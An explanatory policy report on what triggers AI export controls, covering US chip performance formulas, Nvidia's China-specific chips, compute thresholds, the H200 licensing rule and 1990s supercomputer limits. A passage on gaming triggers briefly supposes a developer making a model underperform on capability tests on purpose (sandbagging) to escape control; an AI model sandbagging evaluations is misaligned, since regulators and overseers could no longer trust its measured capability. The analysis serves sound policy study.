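# What triggers AI export controls: dates, capability tests, compute, rankings and other criteria

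## How an export control decides what it covers

An export control is a law that requires government permission to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners. Governments have long used such laws to keep rivals from getting weapons or the means to make them. In October 2022 the United States extended its controls to the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and US and Chinese officials have since adopted or drafted controls that also cover AI models.

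An AI export control needs a trigger, the criterion that decides which chips or models require permission. Officials can choose a chip's speed, a date, the amount of computation used to train a model, a test score, the customer's identity, or their own judgment. A model may require permission under one trigger but not another, and a firm that knows the trigger can plan to avoid it.

### Licences, lists and letters

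The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which control exports of civilian goods that also have military uses. Under BIS's *Part 734*, the chapter on scope, the EAR cover nearly everything inside the United States, US-made items anywhere in the world, and some foreign goods that contain American parts or derive from American technology. But only a "relatively small percentage" of the exports they cover need a license application, according to BIS's *Part 730*, the general introduction to the regulations.

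Some exports are subject to a licence requirement, which means the exporter must get BIS's permission to send the item to a particular place or person. Usually the requirement comes from the Commerce Control List, a catalogue whose entries describe items by their technical properties. The exporter finds the entry that fits the product, checks a chart of countries to see whether the destination requires a licence, and, if it does, looks for an exception. Other requirements depend on who the customer is or what the customer will do with the item, and nearly everything bound for an embargoed country such as Cuba needs a licence.

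The EAR set out licensing policy, which governs how BIS decides applications, separately from the licence requirement. BIS might approve almost every application for one country and refuse almost every one for another, even though the same list entry covers both. The trigger determines only whether a licence is required, so a government can relax a control without changing its trigger by granting more licences. A headline announcing that Washington has "allowed" a chip to be sold could mean either that the trigger has changed or that BIS is granting more licences.

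BIS defends the list's daunting detail by saying that "precise, objective criteria" let exporters work out for themselves how the controls apply to them. It argues in *Part 730* that vaguer criteria would leave exporters dependent on its officials' interpretations. This advantage helps explain why regulators looked for numerical criteria when they turned to AI.

Under US law, a company can export technology without sending it abroad. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee, or describes it aloud, this counts as a "deemed export" to the employee's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An Indian engineer who later became a permanent resident of Canada is therefore treated as Canadian. AI laboratories employ many foreign researchers, so a control on a technology can also restrict who may work on it.

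BIS can also bypass the control list by sending an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company or university that it now needs a licence to send specified items to specified places or customers. According to BIS (2024) guidance, each letter states what requires a licence and, separately, the policy BIS will apply to applications. Ignoring the letter carries the same penalties as breaking any other licence requirement. BIS sent such letters to chip companies in 2022, before it published a general rule that October. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023), a lawyer complained that the letters cover items missing from the control list and do not treat every company equally. Both complaints are accurate, but the letters let BIS act quickly.

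### Chips, weights and remote use

A government that wants to keep advanced AI from a rival can control the chips, the finished model, or remote use of either one.

Chips were the first target. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) controlled advanced computing chips, computers containing them, and some chipmaking equipment. Chips are the most conventional of the targets because they are physical objects with published specifications.

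Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, stored as a large file. Anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, a Just Security article, gives a reason to treat weights as special: whoever possesses them can use the model without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes or study it to build a competitor. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created a control-list entry for the weights of certain advanced models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A new rule formally deleted the entry on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

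Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. These open-weight models are hard to control under the EAR, which exclude published information and software. The Diffusion Rule covered only closed weights.

A Chinese company can train a model remotely on American chips, without any chip entering China, by renting time in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips when the exporter knows they will serve a data centre that sells more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. BIS (2026) said the aim was to prevent firms from using third-country data centres to get around the limits on shipping chips.

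When a person abroad uses a model through a website, the weights stay on the developer's servers. It is unsettled whether this remote use is an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this "far from clear" and points out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to foreign remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law plainly covered it. The Commerce Department nonetheless ordered the developer Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreigners' access to two models.

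A model's answers may still be controlled, because export law applies to information based on its content, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Just Security describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute put plain questions, without any tricks to defeat safeguards, to models from four American developers. Every model produced information that would probably be controlled under the State Department's separate rules for arms, in at least one category of weapon or military equipment. The testers did not check the answers by building anything from them, so the result establishes that the legal problem exists but provides little evidence of how much a foreign army would gain.

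### Measuring danger at one remove

Governments worry about what a model lets someone do, such as break into a power company's network or make a pathogen. That depends on the user's skill, the tools the user adds, whether the safeguards hold, and how well the victims have prepared, so nobody can determine it by examining the model before export. Regulators instead use proxies, which are things they can measure that tend to accompany the danger.

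Training compute is the most common proxy for a model's capability. It is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train the model, and models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. Developers can estimate the figure before training starts. A capability evaluation measures capability more directly by testing what the finished model can do, for example by asking it to find flaws in a piece of software and counting the successes. The count depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into prompts, tools and extra training to bring out the model's full ability, so a low score can result from poor testing as well as from a weak model.

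*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. Each proxy adds another way for the measure to diverge from the risk it is meant to track. But capability is harder to measure than compute, and risk is harder to measure than capability.

Whether a model needs a licence can depend on which criterion a rule uses. Heron, for example, is an invented model whose developer trained it inefficiently, using 2 × 10^26 operations, and released it fourteen months ago without publishing the weights. Heron would need a licence under a rule that covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that US officials have favoured. It would not need one under a rule that covers models able to complete at least fifty of a hundred tasks in breaking into test computers,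 because it completes only 38. Under a rule that covers every model for its first year after release, Heron needed a licence until two months ago but no longer does.

The file is identical in all three cases. Suppose a foreign buyer connects Heron to better hacking tools and it solves 60 of the tasks. Covering Heron under the compute rule then looks like the right decision, but only by luck, because the rule would also have covered a model that was trained inefficiently with as much compute and had no such ability.

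### Six questions to put to a trigger

It matters whether anyone can tell before export if a control applies. Heron's developer could have predicted before training whether the compute rule would cover the model. Under the capability rule, the developer had to finish training first, which left time to act before release but not to plan the investment. The timing matters most for weights, because a government cannot recall a file once a foreign buyer has copied it.

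The same amount of training compute can indicate different levels of danger in different subjects. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set provisional thresholds for reporting models to the government at 10^26 operations for general models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The biology threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because a small model trained only on biology might still help someone make a weapon. A model's age is a cruder guide to danger than compute, and it works to the extent that newer models are stronger and defenders have had time to prepare for the old ones.

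Criteria also differ in how easily a regulated firm can change the result. When a measure becomes a target, people tend to aim at the measure itself, an effect known as Goodhart's law. A developer that avoids control by building a weaker model has done what the regulator wanted, but one that changes only the number has not. Heron's maker might have trained more efficiently, used 9 × 10^25 operations and ended up with the same model outside the compute rule. To avoid the capability rule, it might have made Heron do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* treats compute as difficult to manipulate. That seems right about falsifying the figure for a completed training run, but less so about the next run, which the developer can design with the limit in mind.

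A control's trigger can go out of date quickly. American controls on supercomputers in the 1990s set their limit in millions of theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon caught up, and the Clinton administration had to raise the limit repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the unit itself stopped being useful, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* says that for several years the controls were "ineffective at best". Revising a US regulation through the normal public notice-and-comment process can take several months to several years.

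A fixed compute limit can become outdated in two ways: better training methods produce strong models that fall below it, and cheaper computing brings unremarkable models above it. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, addressed each problem in a different version. An early version covered models trained on more than 10^26 operations and also any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size, so strong models trained with less compute would still be covered. The final version dropped the performance clause and required that training also cost more than $100 million, which would have exempted more models as computing got cheaper.

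Foreign availability is the extent to which buyers can get an equivalent item from sources an export control does not reach. If a Chinese laboratory publishes the weights of a model as good as Heron, a licence requirement on Heron costs its developer sales and denies foreign buyers very little. The EAR contain a procedure for assessing foreign availability, after which BIS may remove or modify a control. But BIS assesses specific items one at a time, and Just Security doubts that such a procedure suits foreign models that can generate new technical information across many controlled fields at once. The assessment also depends on how closely a model must match Heron to count as equivalent, since a buyer who wants to break into badly defended computers may be content with the second-best model.

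Export controls differ in who decides what they cover. Under a numerical limit, the exporter mostly decides by reading a specification, and faces penalties for mistakes. BIS makes the decision when it issues an is-informed letter, which notifies the recipient. Rozenshtein called the June 2026 order to Anthropic "standardless", meaning that it applied no test the company could have consulted beforehand.

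When a company applies for a licence, the Departments of Defense, Energy and State each make an independent recommendation, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Better Information Sharing Would Strengthen Export Controls, Report Says*, a summary of an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. Officials at these departments told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed jointly agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

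A company can appeal if BIS refuses it a license, but if it objects to the trigger itself, it has to contest the rule, and it may have to comply in the meantime. For example, the November 2026 rule on remote use of chips took effect the day it was published, followed by 60 days for public comment.

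## Chip performance limits and the chips designed to fit under them

Since October 2022 the United States has used published performance limits to decide which AI chips need a licence for China. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's leading AI chips, responded by making the A800, H800 and H20 for Chinese customers. Each chip was under the limit in force when it went on sale, and the government later required licences for all three. These chips provide the longest available record of how a manufacturer responds when it knows the exact limit.

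### Speed and links: the 2022 limit

Under its October 2022 rule, BIS required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip had a speed score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting traffic in both directions. The speed score multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. BIS said it would presume against granting most applications.

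The score includes the bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers can often perform 600 trillion on 8-bit ones, and both speeds give a score of 4,800. If a chip's formats produce different scores, the exporter must use the highest. The rule used the speeds that the manufacturer claimed in its manual or brochure.

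The condition on links reflected how companies train large models. They divide the work among thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, and slow links leave chips idle. Requiring fast links as well as high processing speed also left out gaming graphics cards, which can be very fast but have slow links to other chips.

Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip in AI data centres, scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it only just met both conditions. Nvidia needed to get below only one of the two thresholds, so in November 2022 it offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed as the A100 but links of 400 gigabytes per second. In March 2023 it followed with the H800, a version of the newer and much faster H100 with links cut from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. Nvidia also cut the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers, which matter for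 scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI.

BIS had anticipated that Nvidia might limit link speed with a software lock that customers could remove, so the rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed speed. Nvidia could still comply by reducing the speed permanently, which was only a small disadvantage to buyers. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model, which was competitive with leading American models of the time, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers had reserved part of each chip's processing capacity to manage traffic over the slower links.

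In its October 2023 revision, BIS said it had learned that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. The new limits covered both of Nvidia's versions for China, the A800 and the H800. The limits were due to take effect on 17 November, but Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it to apply them to its data-centre chips from 23 October. By then, the A800 had been free of the licence requirement for about eleven months and the H800 for about seven.

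In the same document, BIS defended the short notice it had given in 2022, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. The gap in the link condition gave those buyers more than six months to stockpile A800s.

### Total processing performance and density

BIS rebuilt the criteria in 2023 around two quantities. The first is total processing performance, or TPP:

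TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. This step makes up most of an AI model's computation. The industry counts it as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2. Chip data sheets usually include this doubling, so an exporter multiplies the advertised speed by the bit length and adds up the results for all the processing units on the chip. The exporter must use the "dense" speed, which excludes any gain from skipping zeros in suitable data. Manufacturers of chips that can do this often quote the higher figure.

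TPP is close to the old speed score, and the main threshold stayed at 4,800. BIS made the change partly to fix a flaw in the 2022 rule. A commenter had pointed out that the rule did not define "operations" and that the term had no consistent meaning in the industry. Two companies could therefore have calculated different scores for the same chip. BIS agreed, and worked out the new definition with a technical advisory committee through which it consults industry.

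The second quantity is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area includes only logic dies made with modern, non-planar transistors, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an older production line.

BIS introduced density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones of equal combined power. If Nvidia had cut an H100 into quarters, each quarter would have had a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 threshold, and a buyer could have wired four together. But each would also have had a quarter of the area, so its density would have been the same as the whole chip's and it would still have been restricted. The entry does not apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600, whatever their density. Cutting the H100 into ten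 would therefore have avoided the restriction in principle, though each piece would have needed its own memory, packaging and connections.

BIS dropped the condition on links. In a published reply to one commenter, BIS said it had kept the condition, but the new text of the entry doesn't include it, and National Law Review and the law firm Baker McKenzie both describe it as removed. Without the condition, the controls would have covered many gaming cards, so BIS exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that were not designed or marketed for data centres.

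For data-centre chips going to China, the two quantities produced three levels of control:

| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | A licence |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notice to BIS |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notice to BIS |
| Anything else | Anything else | Nothing under this entry |

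An exporter giving notice had to have a written purchase order and wait 25 days while BIS and other agencies decided whether to object. The exception did not cover military customers. BIS described the chips in this middle group as less powerful, but still able to train large AI systems for "a sufficiently well-resourced actor".

The fastest version of the H100 performs about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second and has a die of 814 square millimetres. Its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, and its performance density is 15,800 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. The TPP is more than three times the limit of 4,800, and the performance density also exceeds its limit of 5.92. The H800 has the same arithmetic speed and die, so its TPP and performance density are the same.

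### The H20 and its memory

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, went on sale in early 2024. It performs about 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 148 × 16, or 2,368. It reportedly uses the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100, with much of the arithmetic capacity disabled, so its density is about 2.9. Either a TPP of 2,400 or a density of 3.2 would have put it in the group that required notice. The H20 was just over 1 per cent below the first limit and about 9 per cent below the second.

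The large die helped Nvidia avoid the notice requirement. At a TPP of 2,368, a chip stays below a density of 3.2 only if its die is larger than 740 square millimetres, so a smaller and cheaper chip of the same speed would have required notice. Above a TPP of 2,400, a chip required notice unless its density was under 1.6, which implies at least 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. Standard equipment cannot print a single die much larger than 850 square millimetres, so Nvidia had come close to the fastest single-die chip that it could sell to Chinese data centres without telling BIS.

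The H20's arithmetic speed was about 85 per cent lower than the H100's, a far larger cut than Nvidia had made for the A800 or H800. But the H20 kept the H100's fast links, which the rule no longer counted, and Nvidia gave it faster memory, which could be read at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. Neither version of the rule counted memory speed, because the 2022 link condition expressly excluded traffic between a processor and its working memory, and TPP measures only arithmetic.

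| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Licence-free for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 | Until August 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 | November 2022 to October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Never |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | March to October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | Early 2024 to April 2025 |
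| H200 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | Never |

Memory bandwidth matters most when a finished model is answering users. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. If a model has 70 billion weights stored in one byte each, or 70 gigabytes, the H100 can read through them about 48 times a second and the H20 about 57 times, so the H20 is faster for a single user. Calculation speed hardly affects this, because each token takes roughly two operations per weight, and the H20 could calculate more than 2,000 tokens a second if its memory could keep up.

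The comparison changes when a data centre serves many people at once, because a chip can read the weights once and produce a token for each of them. On the same figures, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at nearly 300. (Long conversations use additional memory bandwidth, which helps the H20.) In training, where arithmetic is usually the limit, the H20 is far behind. BIS had written the 2023 limits with training in mind, and the H20 was fairly consistent with that aim. But it ran models well, and Chinese companies bought it in large numbers.

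On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China. According to the company's securities filing that month, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government had therefore added the missing measures by notifying one company rather than by amending the published formula. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter and a charge of $4.5 billion for excess stock and purchase commitments. Three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration reversed itself and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments.

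### Evasion or compliance

Critics of Nvidia regard all three chips as evasion. The stated purpose of the controls was to keep China from using advanced computing for weapons, military planning and surveillance, and a chip designed around the limit is designed to be as useful as the limit allows, including to Chinese buyers with those aims. BIS used similar language when it said that the 2023 changes would prevent "technical workarounds". In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off so that China could still do AI with it, she would control the new chip the very next day. But the H20 was on sale for more than a year before the government acted.

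Nvidia says it followed the rules. On Nvidia's *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, in May 2025, its finance chief Colette Kress described the H20 as "designed specifically for the China market" and said the company had sold it with the previous administration's approval. That approval was presumably informal, since the H20 had needed no licence. The text of the 2023 rule gives Nvidia's position some support. In it, BIS set out in detail which chips needed a licence, which needed notice and which needed neither, and said it wanted to leave civilian trade alone where it could. When a commenter suggested that companies' sophisticated compliance programmes made further controls unnecessary, BIS replied that such programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written". BIS therefore had reason to expect that companies would design chips to fit the rules.

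The three chips should be judged differently. With the A800 and H800, Nvidia changed a specification that turned out to matter little and left the capability BIS cared about nearly intact. The H20 was a much weaker chip for training, which is what a performance limit is supposed to produce, and its strength in running models came from a property that BIS had chosen to leave out of its formula. If that was a loophole, BIS could have closed it by changing the formula at any time after the chip appeared. It is harder to say whether Nvidia should have held back voluntarily. A competitor could have sold a similar chip under the same rule.

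### The January 2026 rule

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so it has the same TPP, about 15,800, which is between six and seven times the H20's. For two years, BIS's default was to deny licenses to export it to China. After meeting Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026.

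The rule left the licence trigger unchanged, so an H200 bound for China still needs a licence, but BIS now considers applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth, which the 2023 formula left out, is now a published limit. The limits are just above the specifications of existing chips such as AMD's MI325X, which the rule names alongside the H200 and which has a TPP of roughly 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips are well above the limits. According to the rule's summary, the case-by-case policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

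To get case-by-case review, the exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or take factory capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for American users. Shipments to China and Macau also may not exceed half of what American customers have received since the product's launch. The preamble to the rule expresses this cap in units and the regulation uses aggregate TPP, but the two are equivalent for a single product because every unit has the same TPP.

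This cap depends on past American sales, so China can buy more of an older, popular chip than of a new one. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology (Tang and Tran, 2026), cites researchers who estimated that China could buy just under a million H200s. They expected Chinese factories to make less than half as many comparable chips that year.

The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use, describe the physical security at the receiving site, and name the intended remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. BIS expected the new policy to add about a hundred applications a year.

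Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth and memory capacity are no higher than stated in the application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the sale. It may test a sample that it selects from each batch. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

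The requirement also serves to raise revenue. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200, and Nvidia could otherwise ship it straight to China. Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, so the chips must first enter the country and incur a 25 per cent tariff. Tang and Tran present the tariff as the reason for routing the chips through the United States.

Even so, a chip trigger has the advantage of a clearer test. Engineers can calculate a chip's peak speed from the number and speed of its arithmetic units before the chip is made. A laboratory can then measure the finished chip and compare the two figures. A model's low test score is harder to interpret, since poor elicitation or sandbagging can also produce one. There are fewer ways to hide what a chip can do, although a manufacturer could try to disable some capacity and restore it after export. The arguments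 over the A800, H800 and H20 were about which properties BIS should count, not about whether Nvidia had reported them correctly.

Laboratory testing in the United States cannot establish what happens to a chip in China. Tang and Tran point out that buyers can redirect chips after import or hide the real customer behind a shell company. They add that even an honest declaration of civilian use is hard to interpret, because China's policy is to merge civilian and military development. They expect the rule's effect to depend on enforcement in China, where American officials have little power to inspect.

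### Where H200 sales stand

Sales began slowly, although BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pushed staff to speed up approvals, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

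By then China was restricting imports more tightly than the United States was restricting exports. Beijing wants its companies to rely on domestic chips and was deciding on H200 imports case by case. The first deliveries it approved, to ByteDance and Tencent, arrived in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put the US allowance for each buyer at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Washington had approved ten Chinese companies, so the total could have been about a million chips, in line with the researchers' estimate in February.

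On 17 November 2026 Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper-generation data-centre chips to China. The Hopper generation includes the H200 and H20. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

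Reuters had also reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that some 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. The second figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because $2.4 billion divided by 600,000 chips is only $4,000 each, and an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Kessler's testimony also makes large shipments before July unlikely. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of those chips as sales, or the estimate of the stockpile is too high.

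The American policy appears to remain in place. On 2 December *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, treated the withdrawal of H200 licences as a possible next step for Washington. Nvidia can still apply to sell H200s to China, but it has no current plans to ship any.

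## Dates as the trigger: cut-offs, schedules, freezes and product age

In January 2026, BIS offered case-by-case review only for chips that were within a performance limit and already on sale, so a chip launched a month later would not qualify, even with the H200's exact specifications. A government could also use a date by itself. This is attractive for AI models because it is much easier to establish when a developer released a model than what the model can do.

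### Four ways to use a date

A cut-off covers every item released, or every model trained, after a given day. A product-age rule ends the control on each item a set number of months after its release. A schedule raises a numerical limit on dates fixed in advance, and a freeze prohibits loosening a limit before a given day.

Cut-offs and product-age rules make the date itself the trigger. With a schedule or a freeze, the trigger is still a number, such as a chip's speed, and the date determines when that number can change.

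Heron, a hypothetical model, was released fourteen months ago and trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. A rule that covers models for their first twelve months no longer applies to it. A rule that covers models released after a fixed date applies to Heron permanently if that date was two years ago, but never applies if it was last month. If a rule requires a licence for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and the limit doubles every January, Heron needs a licence only until the first doubling. If Congress freezes the limit for 30 months, Heron needs a licence for at least that long.

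The four also change differently over time. Unless officials move it, a cut-off covers a growing share of the market and, after a few years, practically everything on sale. A product-age rule always covers the same span of recent products. A freeze gets stricter without amendment because ordinary products eventually reach the frozen number.

BIS already uses cut-offs, mostly to manage the change from an old rule to a new one. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) let goods that were aboard a carrier on 31 January 2025 finish their journey under the old terms until 3 March. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on remote use of chips, sets a 90-day deadline for data centres that were already supplying large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other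 listed countries before BIS published the rule. They must get a licence by then if they want to continue. Cut-offs suit these purposes because shipping papers and customer contracts carry dates that BIS can check.

No government has used a release date or training date to trigger controls on AI models, so the evidence on how well such triggers work comes from hardware controls.

### Product age: supercomputers in the 1990s

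The United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, began coordinating their exports in 1984. For seven years they controlled the ten or so fastest machines by name. In 1991 they switched to a speed threshold of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), which ordinary workstations soon began to exceed. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the threshold because her company's workstations had passed it.

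In 1995 the Departments of Commerce and Defense commissioned a study of where to set the limit. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) argued in *Building on the Basics* that a workable limit has to lie between two bounds. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest machine whose spread governments cannot realistically prevent. The upper bound is the speed needed for the least demanding military task that such a machine cannot handle. If the lower bound exceeds the speed needed for every military task that matters, no limit is useful.

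The lower bound depended partly on a computer's age. Goodman and colleagues judged that a computer becomes "uncontrollable" about two years after its maker first ships it. By then the maker usually has a successor on sale, early buyers are reselling their machines, and the maker no longer knows where they all are. Small machines sold through dealers and machines sold in large numbers are especially hard to track, although the companies' estimates of how many units they could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Upgrades made control harder, because a buyer could get a basic multiprocessor workstation, below the limit, for a few hundred thousand dollars and then add processors without the maker's help until the machine was well above it.

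The two-year delay made the lower bound predictable, because the machines that would become uncontrollable in 1997 were already coming onto the market in 1995. Goodman and colleagues put the bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They found two clusters of military applications, one starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and the other at about 10,000. Their forecast implied that computers powerful enough for the start of the first cluster would become uncontrollable within about two years. They recommended recalculating both bounds at least every twelve months.

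The Clinton administration used this reasoning to set a speed limit rather than a product-age rule, so reaching two years old did not by itself free a computer from control. From January 1996, civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia could get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, while the limit for military buyers was 2,000. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces the increases that followed.

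| Date | Speed limit (MTOPS); from 1996, for countries such as China and Russia |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers, up from 20,000 for civilians |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence for China under the 1996 limit.

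GAO, the congressional auditor, thought the case for the 1996 rise in the limits was weak. Its *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) objected that Goodman and colleagues had offered no empirical evidence that two-year-old machines were uncontrollable and had not calculated the cost of tracking older computers. GAO also considered a threshold of somewhere between 200 and several thousand units too vague to apply. The government had asked Goodman and colleagues to assess what countries of concern could do with the machines, but they had not done so because the government did not collect the necessary data. The administration then raised the limits without doing its own threat assessment.

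GAO also checked foreign availability and concluded that China and Russia could not readily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated computer sales abroad and had to follow American rules, and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls.

The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, took the opposite view of the study's record, saying in 1998 that the 1995 prediction had proved correct and that computers faster than 2,000 MTOPS were widely available in commercial markets. The two accounts could both be true, because dealers around the world could be selling a machine even though every company that made it was subject to export controls. Nobody had measured how many machines reached restricted buyers through resale, which was what mattered. Seventeen American computers went illegally to a Russian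 nuclear weapons laboratory, but that case is better evidence of an exporter breaking the rules than of machines becoming untraceable with age.

In a 1998 sequel, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer found the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". It had become hard to find a military use that was extremely important, that a country of concern was likely to pursue, and that a computer whose export could be controlled would make much easier.

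Buyers could also combine machines. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reported that people had linked readily available computers into clusters reaching about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. Officials therefore could not tell from one computer's age or speed how much computing power a buyer could assemble.

The 2002 increase loosened the control for machines that hardly anyone was selling, whereas in the early 1990s the government had reacted too slowly to machines already on sale. The Bush administration reportedly raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS because a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips would run at about that speed. GAO later surveyed ten companies and found that only Unisys had a 32-chip Itanium system, according to IT World Canada. GAO called the decision "analytically weak".

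### A schedule: transistor counts in the foundry rule

An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) described fixed supercomputer limits as obsolete and recommended some form of indexing. An index needs regular measurement, as in the SCALE Act, a draft US bill that would reset its chip limit every year. A schedule is simpler, because officials make all the forecasts at the start and publish the increases.

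BIS included a small schedule in its January 2025 rule for foundries, companies such as TSMC that manufacture chips designed by others. BIS worried that a designer acting for a Chinese buyer would lie to the foundry about a chip's performance. The foundry might not catch the lie, because its contract could forbid it from analysing the design file, and the chip's speed is hard to work out from the file.

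In 2023 BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips use. It then found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have a separate packaging company build it into a more powerful product.

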